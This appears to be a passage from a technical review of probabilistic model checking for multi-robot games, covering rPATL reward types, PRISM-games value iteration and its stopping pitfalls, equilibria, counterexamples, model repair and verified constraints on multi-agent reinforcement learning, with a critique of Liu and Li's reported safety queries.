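Choosing the wrong type can favour plans that fail. With F0, the energy used in runs that end in a collision counts as zero in the average, so a plan that crashes more often appears to use less energy. With Fc, staying put uses the least energy. With F∞, any chance of missing the target makes the expected total infinite, which suits delivery time. If each step counts as 1, `<<p1,p2>> R{"time"}min=? [ F "done" ]` is 2, because the robots take turns. Going together would usually take only one step, but the possible collision makes the expected time infinite.

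In *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues include only the infinite type for targets in their version of the logic. They add two operators that don't need a target, one for the reward at step k and one for the total reward over the first k steps.

An expected total can also hide bad runs. A robot that uses 50 units of energy on nine trips out of ten and 150 on the tenth uses 60 on average. It meets a limit of 100 on expected energy use, but if its battery holds 100 units, it will stop in an aisle on one trip in ten. For such cases, Chen and colleagues add a version of "until" with a limit on the reward. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩P≥0.99[true Uʳ≤100 "delivered"] means that the coalition can deliver within 100 units on at least 99% of runs, which this robot does on only 90%.

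### Liu and Li's three results

Liu and Li checked three queries, and *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems* gives these results:

| Query | Result |
|---|---|
| `<<player1,player2>> Pmax=? [ F "reach_target" ]` | 1.0 |
| `<<player1,player2>> Rmin=? [ C ]` | 0.0 |
| `<<player1,player2>> Pmin=? [ F "safe" ]` | 1.0 |

A much more dangerous crossing can produce these same three numbers, which seem to show that the robots reach the target with no penalty and certain safety. Suppose that two robots entering together always collide (`pc` = 1) and that each run has a time limit of ten steps. Suppose also that "reach_target" means both robots are across, the reward counts collisions, and "safe" means the robots are not in a collision. The first query gives 1.0 because the robots can take turns, and the second gives 0.0 because taking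 turns causes no collisions. The third gives 1.0 because the robots start in a safe state, and "eventually" includes the starting state.

The first result concerns only the robots' best strategy. The second query computes the lowest expected total of a reward. If the reward counts collisions, a result of 0.0 means that some strategy avoids them, possibly by standing still, but if it counts deliveries, 0.0 means only that some strategy delivers nothing. The query doesn't name a reward structure, so the reader has to check the model file to see what is counted. PRISM also restricts this kind of total to stopping games, in which every strategy leads with probability 1 to final states without reward. A game in which robots can wait forever is not a stopping game, which is why the dangerous crossing needed a time limit.

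The third query could be the strongest. If the game has no third player, a minimum of 1.0 covers every joint strategy. Suppose "safe" labels a final state that robots can enter only if they have never collided. Then all the behaviour that the model allows ends without a collision, which is about as good a result as a check can give. If "safe" labels any state without a collision, the result is empty. To find out whether the team stays safe, the engineer can replace F with G:

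`<<player1,player2>> Pmin=? [ G "safe" ]`

In the dangerous crossing this is 0, and in the original one it is 0.8.

If the game has a third player, such as a person or a forklift, then in the third query the robots try to avoid the safe states while the third player tries to bring them about. A result of 1.0 may therefore depend on the third player's help. An engineer who wants to know whether the robots can reach safety despite the third player needs Pmax.

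Anyone relying on these results therefore has to look up the definitions of both labels, the reward structure and the list of players in Liu and Li's model. The numbers alone support only the claim that the robots in the model can reach their target.

### One strategy for several requirements

Even with good labels, separate queries can have different best strategies. At the crossing, `<<p1,p2>> Pmax=? [ F<=1 "done" ]` is 0.8 and `<<p1,p2>> Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]` is 0. The robots achieve the first value by going together and the second by taking turns or waiting, so no strategy achieves both.

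The simplest remedy is to put both requirements in one path formula. `<<player1,player2>> Pmax=? [ !"collision" U "reach_target" ]` gives the highest probability that a single strategy can achieve of reaching the target without a collision on the way. "Until" doesn't cover what happens after the target is reached, such as the trip back. An extended logic, rPATL*, can cover this with combinations like (G safe) ∧ (F target). Chen and colleagues give a similar example, in which a player has to eventually stay in "success" states forever while visiting only "safe" ones. In the worst case, the extension greatly increases the computation needed for checking.

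When the requirements are separate quantities that compete, a multi-objective query is the better tool. The robots at the crossing could share a random signal that sends both in at once with probability λ and otherwise makes them take turns. They would then finish in one step with probability 0.8λ and collide with probability 0.2λ. If the limit on collisions is 0.01, λ can be at most 0.05, and the robots finish in one step only 4% of the time. The separate queries promised 80%. A multi-objective query has the form

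`<<p1,p2>> ( R{"fast"}>=0.04 [ C ] & R{"collisions"}<=0.01 [ C ] )`

where "fast" is a reward of 1 for finishing in one step. It is true only if one strategy meets both bounds.

PRISM supports these queries only for turn-based games, and the objectives in a query must be of the same type. The engineer would have to rewrite the crossing so that robot 1 chooses before robot 2, and limit the length of a run. This order doesn't change the answer because both robots belong to the coalition. Each bound also applies to a separate average over runs, so a strategy that meets each of two requirements on 90% of runs may meet both on as few as 80%. "Reach the target without colliding" therefore still belongs in a single path formula.

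### Robots with different goals

A formula for robot 1 alone treats robot 2 as an opponent, and a formula for both treats them as a single player. Neither suits robots from two contractors, because each has its own jobs to finish and no reason to stop the other. For such cases, Kwiatkowska and colleagues extend rPATL with formulas about Nash equilibria, which are sets of strategies where no player gains by changing only its own strategy. A game may have many equilibria, so they look for one with the highest sum of the players' values, called a social-welfare equilibrium.

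`<<p1:p2>> max=? ( P[ F<=2 x1=1 ] + P[ F<=2 x2=1 ] )`

At the crossing, with a deadline of two steps, the two robots' probabilities of crossing in time add up to 2. One robot goes first, the other follows, and both are certain to be across by the deadline. If the deadline is one step, the sum falls to 1.6 and both robots go at once. Neither gains by waiting, since it would certainly miss the deadline. This equilibrium has a 20% risk of collision, so a safety requirement has to be included in the goals or checked separately.

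The sum also doesn't show how much each player contributes to it. In PRISM's grid example, two robots swap corners. When the grid has an odd number of squares per side and the deadline is looser, it is better overall for one robot to take the diagonal and the other a longer route, which gives them unequal chances of arriving in time.

An engineer can ask for fairness instead, but the result may be worse for everyone. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-Based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) describes three cars at an intersection, where the second car's path conflicts with those of the other two. A car that gets through scores 5, a car that yields scores −5, all three score −10 if everyone yields, and an accident lowers a car's score by 100 or 1,000. In the social-welfare equilibrium, the second car yields and the scores are 5, −5 and 5. The Nash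 equilibrium with the smallest differences between scores gives about −9.3, −9.9 and −9.3, because all three cars nearly always yield.

A correlated equilibrium, in which the players act on a shared random signal like a traffic light, does much better here. Half the time the second car yields, and half the time the other two do, so each car's expected score is 0. Warehouse robots would all need to receive a real signal, such as a message from a traffic controller.

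An equilibrium result holds for a robot only while the others have the goals that the engineer gave them and follow their equilibrium strategies, whereas a coalition formula holds whatever the others do. Kwiatkowska and colleagues also guarantee that their method converges for unbounded probability goals only if the game has no loop that the players can either stay in forever or leave. Two robots waiting at the crossing are in such a loop, so the query above has a deadline.

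### Testing a formula on a bad model

Errors in a formula can be hard to spot by reading it. PRISM's guide uses `F !"crash2" U "goal2"` to express the goal that a player reaches its destination without crashing. Because of the extra `F`, a robot that crashes, recovers and then arrives also satisfies the formula. A formula that passes on a good model may be too lenient in the same way, so it is worth also checking it on models that ought to fail.

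1. Work out by hand what the formula should give on a small model such as the crossing.
2. Make a reckless version of the model. At the crossing, remove the option to wait, and let robots that collide recover and get across afterwards.
3. Make a frozen version in which the robots can never go.
4. Run the formula on all three versions. If it passes a version that violates the requirement, correct the formula or its labels.
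5. Test the labels by forcing an accident. A head-on swap on PRISM's grid leaves `F "crash"` at 0, and no change to the formula will help until the label covers swaps.
6. When the formula passes on the real model, step through the strategy that the checker found, in case it succeeds by waiting forever.

For the coalition of both robots, with "safe" again meaning that they are not in a collision, steps 1 to 4 give these values:

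| Query | Original | Reckless | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [ F "done" ]` | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `Pmin=? [ F "safe" ]` | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| `Pmin=? [ F "collision" ]` | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| `Pmax=? [ !"collision" U "done" ]` | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

Only the last query detects both bad models. The query about "done" misses the reckless robots, the one about "collision" misses the frozen ones, and the one about "safe" misses both.

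## Checking the model and repairing it

The crossing has only five states, so an engineer can work out the value of a formula by hand. For a game with millions of states, PRISM-games uses value iteration, which starts with a crude estimate for every state and repeatedly improves them all. The result is usually a close approximation, but it can be badly wrong. When a requirement fails, the engineer also has to find out whether the model or the robots' behaviour is at fault, because the two need different repairs.

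### Value iteration when the players take turns

The checker works through a formula from the inside out. It first finds the states that satisfy the innermost part, such as `x1=1`, and these become the targets for the operator around it. Target states start with the value 1 and all other states with 0. In each round, the checker recalculates the value of every non-target state s from the values of the previous round:

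xₖ₊₁(s) = opt over a of Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · xₖ(s′)

Here, a is an available action, s′ is a possible next state, and Δ(s, a)(s′) is the probability of reaching it. In a Pmax query, "opt" means the maximum if the state belongs to the coalition and the minimum if it belongs to an opponent. If the formula has a step limit k, Chen and colleagues get the exact value after k rounds. Without a limit, the values rise towards the true value, and the program must use a stopping rule.

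Suppose robot 1 wants to get across without a collision, and a hostile robot 2 sees each of robot 1's moves before choosing its own. If robot 2 is already across, robot 1 can follow safely, so that state has the value 1. Let v be the current estimate of the starting state's value.

- If robot 1 has chosen to go, robot 2 can go too, which gives 0.8, or wait, which gives 1. It picks 0.8.
- If robot 1 has chosen to wait, robot 2 can go, which leaves the crossing free and gives 1, or wait, which leads back to the start and gives v. It picks v.
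- Robot 1 picks the better of the two, so the new estimate is max(0.8, v).

The estimate starts at 0, rises to 0.8 and stays there. Robot 1 may as well go immediately, because robot 2 will wait as long as robot 1 does.

Computing expected rewards takes an extra step if some actions have zero reward. In the earlier energy example, each attempt to go uses 5 units and waiting uses none, so the two robots need 10 units to take turns. An iteration that started from 0 would stay there, because waiting uses no energy and leads to a state whose estimate is also 0. For the reward type that treats a missed target as infinite, Chen and colleagues first replace every zero reward with a small positive one, so the total keeps growing while the robots wait. This gives an estimate that is never too low, and they then iterate down from it to the correct value using the original rewards.

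### A matrix game in every state

When both robots choose at the same time, the checker can't take a maximum and then a minimum, because neither robot knows the other's move. It has to consider the whole table of robot 1's chances:

| | Robot 2 goes | Robot 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 goes | 0.8 | 1 |
| Robot 1 waits | 1 | v |

This is a matrix game, in which one player picks a row, the other picks a column, and they have opposite interests. Such a game has a value that the row player can guarantee on average by choosing at random with the right probabilities, and the column player can stop it from guaranteeing more. Kwiatkowska and colleagues find this value by solving a linear program for each state in each round. If p is the probability that robot 1 goes, the program for the crossing is

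maximise w subject to w ≤ 0.8p + (1 − p), w ≤ p + v(1 − p) and 0 ≤ p ≤ 1.

The two limits on w correspond to robot 2's two options. At the best p they are equal, which gives

p = (1 − v)/(1.2 − v) and w = (1 − 0.8v)/(1.2 − v).

The checker replaces v with w and repeats. Starting from v = 0, it gets 5/6, 10/11, 15/16 and, after n rounds, 1 − 1/(5n + 1). The step-limited values in the previous section (0.8, 0.9, 0.933) were slightly lower because robot 1 had to use one of its steps to follow robot 2 across, whereas here the state with robot 2 across has value 1 from the start. Kwiatkowska and colleagues note that analyzing the game's structure can find states with a value of 0 or 1 before the iteration begins.

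The values tend to 1, but no single strategy for robot 1 attains 1. After 447 rounds, p has fallen to about 0.0022. If robot 1 goes with this probability at each step, it crosses safely with a probability of at least 0.99955. However, if robot 2 stands still, robot 1 takes about 447 steps on average to move. A smaller p raises the guaranteed probability of crossing safely but lengthens the wait, and at p = 0 robot 1 never moves.

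If the robots cooperate, the checker only has to pick the best entry in the table. That entry is 1, which the robots get when one goes and the other yields.

### How hard the computation is

Chen and colleagues prove that checking an rPATL formula on a turn-based game is in the complexity class NP ∩ coNP, so both a "yes" and a "no" answer have a short proof that a program can verify quickly. For a simple formula, the proof is a strategy for the coalition if the answer is "yes" and for its opponents if it is "no". Fixing that strategy leaves only the other side with choices, which makes the remaining problem much easier.

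The result holds only if the formula does not use the F0 reward type and step limits are written in unary, so that a limit of 1,000 counts as a thousand symbols instead of four digits. For arbitrary rPATL formulas, Chen and colleagues place the problem in NEXP ∩ coNEXP, where proofs can be exponentially long. With F0, the best strategy may depend on how much reward has been collected so far.

Nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can find these short proofs, even for simple two-player games of this kind. Value iteration can determine whether a value exceeds a threshold if it runs for long enough, but the best bound that Chen and colleagues cite on how long that takes is exponential in the size of the game. It did much better in their case studies, where each extra decimal place in the stopping threshold added a roughly constant number of rounds.

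Kwiatkowska and colleagues give PSPACE as the worst-case complexity of checking concurrent games, a class that contains NP and coNP and is probably larger. In practice, solving the linear programs takes most of the time. On 2.8 GHz machines with 32 GB of memory, one turn-based game with 2.9 million states took about 14 minutes to check, and one concurrent game with 3.0 million states took about 70 minutes. The games and formulas were different, so the times are only roughly comparable. The concurrent crossing also converges more slowly than Chen and colleagues' examples. Each extra decimal place in the threshold roughly triples the number of rounds the crossing needs.

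### When the program stops too early

Chen and colleagues' program stops when no state's value changes by more than a set threshold between rounds. Kwiatkowska and colleagues likewise rely on "classical convergence criteria" in PRISM-games 3.0. But the values can still be far from correct when they change little between rounds.

With a threshold of 0.000001, the concurrent crossing meets this test after about 447 rounds. The estimate is then 0.99955, so the error is about 0.00045, about 450 times the threshold. Getting the error below 0.000001 would take about 200,000 rounds. A program that stopped at 447 would reject the requirement `<<p1>> P>=0.9999 [ F x1=1 ]`, although robot 1 has strategies that meet it. Identifying in advance that the starting state has value 1 would prevent this mistake. It would not help if robot 1 also broke down on one solo crossing in a hundred, because the value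 would then be 0.99 and the iteration would approach it about as slowly.

That error is cautious, since it makes robot 1 look less capable than it is. But when the value is a collision risk, stopping early is dangerous because it underestimates the risk. Suppose two robots repeat the same trip until they either collide or go out of service, each with a probability of 0.0000009 per trip. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of an eventual collision is 0.5. Value iteration starts from 0, and the first round raises the estimate to 0.0000009. This change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports a risk of less than one in a million.

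*Interval Iteration for Markov Decision Processes* describes a remedy for models with a single decision-maker. The program also computes a second sequence of estimates, which starts above the true value, and stops only when the upper and lower sequences are close together. In the example of the repeated trip, the upper estimate would still be almost 1 after one round, so the program would continue.

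With two opposing players, the upper sequence can get stuck. At the turn-based crossing, the update is max(0.8, v), so an upper estimate of 1 stays at 1 forever. Waiting appears to be worth 1 only because it leads back to the same estimate. *Playing Games with Your PET* (Meggendorfer and Weininger, 2024) presents a tool, PET2, that corrects this with a step called deflating. The tool looks for groups of states in which a player would want to remain. It compares the value of staying there forever with that of the player's best way out, and lowers the estimate to the better of the two. At the crossing, staying is worth 0 and going is worth 0.8, so the upper estimate drops to 0.8, which matches the lower one.

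Meggendorfer and Weininger write that the tools PRISM-games and Tempest give no guarantee of this kind and returned wrong results, which they call unacceptable for safety-critical uses. PET2 reads models in PRISM's language, but only turn-based ones. It can compute long-run average rewards and the probability of reaching or avoiding states, but not total rewards such as delivery time.

Bounded iteration also exists in theory for concurrent games with reachability and safety goals. PRISM lists version 3.2.1, from January 2024, as the current release of PRISM-games. Anyone using it for a value close to a required limit should first find out which stopping test it applies. There are also two ways to get guaranteed bounds on a concurrent game with methods made for simpler models:

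1. Check two turn-based versions of the game with PET2. The version in which the opponent moves second gives a lower bound on the concurrent value, and the version in which the coalition moves second gives an upper bound. For the crossing, these are 0.8 and 1, which may be too far apart to be useful.
2. Take the strategy that PRISM-games computed for the coalition, fix it, and treat the opponents as the only decision-maker. Interval iteration then bounds what this strategy achieves. If robot 1 goes with probability 0.0022 at each step, robot 2's best reply is to go at once, and robot 1 still succeeds with probability 0.99955.

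The second method is usually better for robots, because it checks a strategy they might follow. It also works when the original iteration stopped too early, since it doesn't depend on the reported value.

### What counts as a counterexample

After a failed check, the engineer needs to know what went wrong. Liu and Li use single trajectories, or runs, as counterexamples to show this. A single run is enough if the robots must never collide, because one run with a collision refutes the requirement. It may not be enough if the requirement allows some collisions.

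Suppose each robot tosses its own coin at every step and goes with probability 0.5, and the limit on the probability of a collision is 0.05. Both robots go in the first step and collide with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.05, which is within the limit. They both wait once and then collide with probability 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. These two paths have a total probability of 0.0625, so both are needed to show that the robots exceed the limit. Later paths add 0.003125 and so on, bringing the total to about 0.067. It would take five paths to show that the robots exceed a limit of 0.0666. If the limit were 0.07, the robots would meet it with all the same colliding paths, so showing the engineer one of these paths doesn't explain a failure.

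In this example, the robots' strategies are fixed. In a game they are open, and the evidence depends on who controls the choices:

| Failed requirement | Value | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
| `<<>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]` | 0.2 | A joint strategy (both go) and enough colliding paths, here just one |
| `<<p1>> P>=0.9 [ F x1=1 ]`, with robot 2 moving second | 0.8 | A strategy for robot 2: copy what robot 1 has just done |
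| `<<p1,p2>> P>=0.9 [ F<=1 "done" ]` | 0.8 | A comparison of all four joint actions, of which the best gives 0.8 |

The middle row uses an equivalence from Chen and colleagues: if a coalition can't ensure a probability of at least q, its opponents can keep the probability below q. To verify the evidence, the engineer fixes robot 2's copying strategy and computes robot 1's best reply. A recording of a single run wouldn't be enough, because the claim covers everything robot 1 might try.

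In the last row, there is no opponent, so the requirement fails because no plan is good enough. A run in which one plan goes wrong doesn't rule out the others. This applies to all three of Liu and Li's queries, which put both players in the coalition. If the best probability of reaching the target had been too low, a trajectory would not have explained why. Their queries also return a number ("=?"), so they can't be violated until the engineer adds a limit such as P>=0.99.

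### Refining the model or restricting the robots

In Liu and Li's loop, the engineer splits or removes states or actions as soon as a counterexample is found. The engineer should first check whether the counterexample can happen outside the model, by replaying it in a detailed simulator or looking for it in the robots' logs. If it can't happen, the model is inaccurate and needs refining. If it can, a more accurate model will contain it too, and the robots' behavior has to change.

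Established methods of abstraction refinement deal with the first case. In *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann check neural network policies using an abstraction that includes everything the policy can do in the full model, and possibly more. If the abstraction is safe, so is the policy. If it isn't, the counterexample may come from the extra behaviour, and they use the counterexample to refine the abstraction. An engineer's hand-written model of a warehouse isn't guaranteed to include everything the policy can do, so passing a check after a split is weaker evidence that the policy is safe.

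The earlier trials, with 18 collisions in 50 loaded entries and 2 in 50 empty ones, show how the two repairs can work together. Suppose the limit is `<<>> P<=0.05 [ F "collision" ]`.

1. The model with a single collision probability of 0.2 fails the check. The counterexample is that both robots go and collide.
2. The trial log contains 20 such collisions, so the counterexample is real. It also shows that nearly all of them involved heavy loads.
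3. The engineer splits the starting state into "loaded" and "empty". The collision probability is now 0.36 from the loaded state and 0.04 from the empty one, so only the loaded state fails.
4. The engineer forbids the robots to go together when loaded. The probability falls to 0 in the loaded state, remains 0.04 in the empty one, and the check passes.

Without the split, the engineer would have had to forbid joint entry everywhere, which would have prevented the empty robots from using a faster way across even though it met the limit.

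But splitting states leaves less data for each one. The check passed with an estimate of 0.04, which now rests on 2 collisions in 50 trials. That evidence barely supports the estimate, since Wilson's 95% interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.13. At the same collision rate, the engineer would need more than 1,800 trials to bring the upper end down to 0.05.

A loop that refines the model only after a failed check can also miss serious risks. If the limit had been 0.25, the original model would have passed at 0.2 and the loop would have stopped in the first round, even though the loaded robots would still have collided 36 times in 100. A passing check produces no counterexample to reveal this, so the engineer has to look for states that group together situations with very different risks, even when every requirement holds.

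Removing states is riskier than removing actions. If an engineer deletes only the collision state from the crossing, joint entry always succeeds in the model, which then passes every collision check even though the robots have not changed. A sound way to remove an unsafe state is to remove every action that can lead to it. If this leaves an earlier state with no actions, that state must be removed too, and the engineer continues backwards until nothing more needs removing. This rules out collisions entirely, which a limit of 0.05 does not require.

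The engineer can remove only actions that the team controls. Removing a person's option to step into the aisle makes the model pass, but it assumes that the person will stay out. The warehouse needs a barrier or a light curtain to make that assumption true.

### Removing "both go" takes coordination

No rule that each robot applies on its own can make the obvious repair at the crossing, which is to remove the joint action "both go" and keep the other three. Each robot chooses from its own list of actions, and the game allows every combination of the two lists, so if both lists contain "go", the game allows "both go". Choosing randomly doesn't fix this. If the robots go with independent probabilities a and b, they go together with probability ab, which is 0 only if one of them never goes.

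The robots therefore need either a shared signal, such as a message from a traffic controller, or a fixed priority. To give robot 1 priority in the PRISM-games model, the engineer writes a separate module for robot 2 with one extra condition, `x1=1`:

```
module robot2
  x2 : [0..1] init 0;
  [go2]   x2=0 & x1=1 & !crash -> (x2'=crash'?0:1);
  [wait2] true -> true;
endmodule
```

Robot 2 can now go only when robot 1 is across. The collision probability is 0 for every strategy of both robots, and together they can still get across in two steps. But the repair removes more than "both go". It also removes the option for robot 2 to go first, which changes another result:

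| Query | Original | Robot 1 has priority |
|---|---|---|
| `<<>> Pmax=? [ G !"collision" ]` | 0.8 | 1 |
| `<<p1,p2>> Pmax=? [ F "done" ]` | 1 | 1 |
| `<<p2>> Pmax=? [ F x2=1 ]` | 1 (not attained) | 0 |

The top row gives the worst case over both robots' choices. The bottom row falls to 0 because robot 1 may never go. A cooperative robot is unlikely to choose this, but a robot with a flat battery would have the same effect, and robot 2 would wait behind it indefinitely. The engineer therefore has to repeat all the checks after each repair, including those that had already passed.

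Alternating turns at every step would solve this. Each robot may go only on its own turn, so they never go together, and a stalled robot 1 can't hold up robot 2. But both robots have to agree on whose turn it is. If one misses a message, they may enter together again, and the model will show this only if the engineer has included lost messages.

### When the loop stops without a solution

If an engineer only removes actions, Liu and Li's loop must end, because a finite model has finitely many actions. Splitting states has no such limit. An engineer can divide the load's weight into three classes, then ten, and each split adds states to check and probabilities to estimate. In practice, the loop often has to stop when there are no more data to tell the new states apart.

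Removing the team's actions can't repair some failures. It can lower the worst-case risk, but it can't improve the best result the team can achieve, because it only takes options away. If a Pmax requirement for the whole team fails, such as the requirement that both robots finish in one step with probability 0.9, the engineer can stop removing actions at once. Removing actions also can't satisfy two requirements that conflict, such as finishing in one step at least half the time and keeping the collision probability to at most 0.01.

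A reported failure may also come from the numerical method. If the true value is exactly 0.95 and the requirement is P>=0.95, an iteration from below may stop at 0.949999, and the model checker would report a failure. The engineer would then look for a counterexample that doesn't exist. When a value is this close to the limit, it makes sense to bound the error before changing the model.

If the failure is real and neither repair helps, the engineer has to change the requirement or the warehouse. The check can show how large the change must be. Against a hostile robot 2 that moves second, robot 1 gets across with probability 1 − `pc`, where `pc` is the probability of a collision when both robots go. With `pc` at 0.2, robot 1's chance of crossing is 0.8, and meeting a requirement of 0.95 would mean reducing `pc` to 0.05. Lower speeds, better brakes or a wider crossing might achieve this, but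 the engineer would have to repeat the trials to measure the new value.

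## Using the verified model to restrict learning

The repaired crossing model passes its collision check because robot 2 may go only when robot 1 is across, which makes the collision probability 0 whatever else the robots do. This restriction affects a learning program only once an engineer builds it into the training, and how much of the guarantee still holds depends on how the engineer does that.

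### Four links between a check and a learner

| Link | At the crossing | What it enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid actions | Delete "go" from robot 2's options until robot 1 is across | No forbidden action at any step, even during exploration | Robot 1 never goes, so neither robot crosses |
| Require an abstract plan | Robot 1 crosses, then robot 2; training settles speed and path | The order of the steps | A dangerous path or speed within a step, or a step that never ends |
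| Set a cost limit | Allow at most 0.01 expected collisions per run | An average, once training has found a policy within the limit | Collisions during training, and in up to one run in 100 afterwards |
| Alter the reward | Subtract a penalty for each collision | Nothing | Any collision risk that raises the expected return |

An engineer who restricts learning by forbidding actions must use the strongest check, one with an empty coalition such as `<<>> P<=0.01 [ F "collision" ]`, because the learner may try any action that remains. If the engineer has verified only that a safe joint strategy exists, the robots have to be given that strategy as a plan, which is less flexible because robot 2 has to wait for robot 1 even when robot 1 is late.

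Under the cost limit in the table, the robots may still enter together in 5% of runs. The limit doesn't specify where the danger is, so the robots have to learn this by colliding, preferably in a simulator. The checked game can at least show that some strategy stays within the limit. Lei, Bi and colleagues (2026) use a cost limit for two four-legged robots that carry a load together through narrow spaces. They keep the sum of the team's constraint costs below an upper bound, which doesn't control how the costs are divided between the robots.

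The model can also help to set a penalty for collisions. Suppose that entering together raises the expected return by G before any penalty and causes 0.2 collisions on average. The penalty per collision then has to exceed G/0.2 = 5G, and an engineer might choose 6G to leave a margin. But the trials at the crossing gave an interval of about 0.13 to 0.29 for the collision probability. If it is 0.13, the crossing is less dangerous than the engineer assumed, and a penalty of 6G reduces the expected return by only 0.78G. Training would then favour entering together, and the robots would collide in 13 runs out of 100.

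### The link in Liu and Li's method

In *Runtime Verification-Based Safe MARL for Optimized Safety Policy Generation for Multi-Robot Systems*, Liu and Li write that the verified SCMG "guides" their training algorithm, SCPO. The steps of SCPO suggest that this guidance takes the form of a cost limit and perhaps an altered reward. Each robot's update raises its return subject to a cost constraint, and another update includes "intrinsic rewards and safety terms". No step, as they describe it, deletes an action that failed a check or makes the robots follow a verified strategy. The algorithm also doesn't specify how the SCMG would supply the cost limit or the safety terms.

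Liu and Li's description of the last step in each round of SCPO refers to "ensuring that the cumulative risk and the probability of risk events are bounded", but doesn't explain how the SCMG achieves this. Riley and colleagues use nearly the same words for their own method, where the bound comes from a verified policy that restricts what the robots may do.

Anyone who rebuilds the method therefore has to choose a link, and the three results that Liu and Li report suit different ones:

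- The probability of 1.0 of reaching the target comes from a best joint strategy, which could serve as an abstract plan.
- The lowest expected total of 0.0 could justify a cost limit of 0, provided that the reward counts collisions.
- The minimum probability of 1.0 of reaching "safe" could justify free exploration, but only on the strict reading of "safe" discussed earlier and without a third player.

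### Assured multi-agent reinforcement learning

Riley and colleagues' earlier method, from 2021, links the verified model to learning more clearly. Their simulated nuclear plant has six rooms, and their abstract Markov decision process records where the two robots are and whether each room has been visited zero, one, two or at least three times. The model leaves out travel times and movement within rooms. To calculate battery use, it assumes the longest distance between two places.

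Room 4 is the radioactive room, and each visit adds to the cumulative risk. Entering and leaving by Hallway A takes 30 seconds and adds 0.03, while using Hallway D both ways takes 46 seconds and adds 0.07. Entering by one hallway and leaving by the other takes 34 seconds and adds 0.04.

Riley and colleagues wrote the requirements in PCTL, a logic that can express probabilities but not coalitions of agents. Besides meeting the visit and risk requirements described earlier, the robots had to keep at least 0.35 of their battery. The risk limit of 0.20 is loose, because three visits to Room 4 add between 0.09 and 0.21 to the risk, and the only three-visit plan that exceeds the limit is the one that uses Hallway D every time.

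PRISM then computed a policy that met the requirements while minimising battery use and risk. This policy is a list of moves, each specifying a robot, its current room and its next room. The resulting restrictions gave each robot two rooms of its own and two shared with the other. Within these restrictions, the robots learned by Q-learning, which estimates the long-run reward of each action in each state. Both the restricted robots and an unrestricted pair trained for 200 episodes with an exploration probability of 0.5.

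The unrestricted robots needed more than 150 episodes before they consistently completed all the visits, and one often ran out of battery. Their final policy had the lowest possible risk but broke the battery requirement. The restricted robots took more risk than that policy, but they never exceeded the limit and learned to finish sooner.

Riley and colleagues also report that the restricted robots "quickly learn" to save enough battery, which suggests that the restrictions didn't enforce this from the start. Dividing up the rooms prevents some waste, but a robot can still drive back and forth between its own rooms. The verified policy met both the risk and battery requirements, but the restrictions seem to have fully enforced only the risk limit during training. An engineer using this method should check the division of rooms itself, including every route it still allows.

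Riley (2022), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Quantitatively Verified Constraints*, a doctoral thesis, extended the method to three navigation cases:

- The radiation patrol now had three maps, with five learning runs for each experiment. Two identical robots patrolled the first map with and without restrictions. The second map served to compare three learning algorithms, and the third had three robots of different kinds.
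- In an infiltration game, three agents collected flags from nine rooms while avoiding surveillance cameras. They learned with neural networks, which replace the table of estimates in ordinary Q-learning.
- In a search-and-rescue task, the agents had to reach flags while avoiding unstable ground in the doorways as far as possible.

The search-and-rescue task also shows what to do when the first model is wrong. After correcting the links between some of the rooms, Riley computed a new abstract policy and compared it with the old one to decide which learned estimates to keep. Keeping these estimates, mainly those for three of the rooms, reduced the learning time. A further extension changes the restrictions while the agents are running. Riley reports that the policies met their safety and functional requirements in all three cases.

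### A proof that the requirement carries over

Riley and colleagues built their abstract model by hand, so their guarantee depends on whether the engineer merged the right states. In *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors*, El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021) generate the abstract model automatically and prove that it preserves certain requirements.

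The abstract Markov game merges states of a detailed game and replaces single actions with options. An option is a routine of several steps, such as "go to room B", with its own policy and stopping condition. All the robots must finish their current options before any starts another.

The proof requires the two games to be stutter bisimilar, which means that they behave alike except for the number of steps they take within a merged state. There are three conditions:

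1. Every state in either game has a partner in the other.
2. Partners have the same labels.
3. For any joint action in one state, its partner has a joint option that leads to each group of equivalent states with the same probability, without passing through any other group on the way.

If these conditions hold, both games satisfy the same formulas of "weak" PCTL, which has no "next" operator and no step limits. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a requirement such as `F<=5 x1=1`, because five steps in the abstract game may correspond to fifty real steps. It also doesn't cover coalitions, so we can't use it to transfer a result about what robot 1 can achieve against a hostile robot 2.

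To build the abstract game, the algorithm first groups states that have the same labels. It then splits any group in which one state has a transition that another can't match, and repeats this until no such group remains. Unlike Liu and Li's loop, it does this without waiting for a check to fail. If the detailed game records the load, the algorithm would therefore separate loaded robots from empty ones even if their average risk was acceptable. But the algorithm takes the detailed game as its input, so the proof only connects the abstract game to the detailed one, and doesn't show that either matches the robots.

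The third condition would also require the robots to coordinate when they finish their options. El Mqirmi and colleagues relax this requirement during training so that each robot can finish separately, but the theorem then covers fewer formulas. It still covers formulas about a single robot's labels and formulas of the form "eventually", but no longer covers `!"collision" U "done"`, the one query that exposed both the reckless and the frozen crossing. An engineer can work around this by adding a label "crashed" that stays true after any collision and requiring `F ("done" & !"crashed")`.

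In their experiment, three agents collected six flags under surveillance cameras. The game had about 820 million states, compared with about 15,000 for one agent. They generated 1,000 abstract joint policies and checked them with Storm, another probabilistic model checker. Only one policy met all the requirements. During training, a shield blocked any action that departed from this policy. When this happened, the agent stayed where it was and lost one point.

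| Result | Requirement | Checked abstract policy | Trained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 is caught | below 0.3 | 0.297 | 0.118 |
| Agent 3 is caught | below 0.3 | 0.176 | 0.052 |
| All agents reach the goal | at least 0.8 | 0.839 | 0.838 |

The checked probabilities of being caught are higher because El Mqirmi and colleagues used the camera's detection rates for an agent in full view. They used the rates for a hidden agent when checking the probability of reaching the goal. Without the shield, agents entered a state outside the abstract policy in 61% of training episodes.

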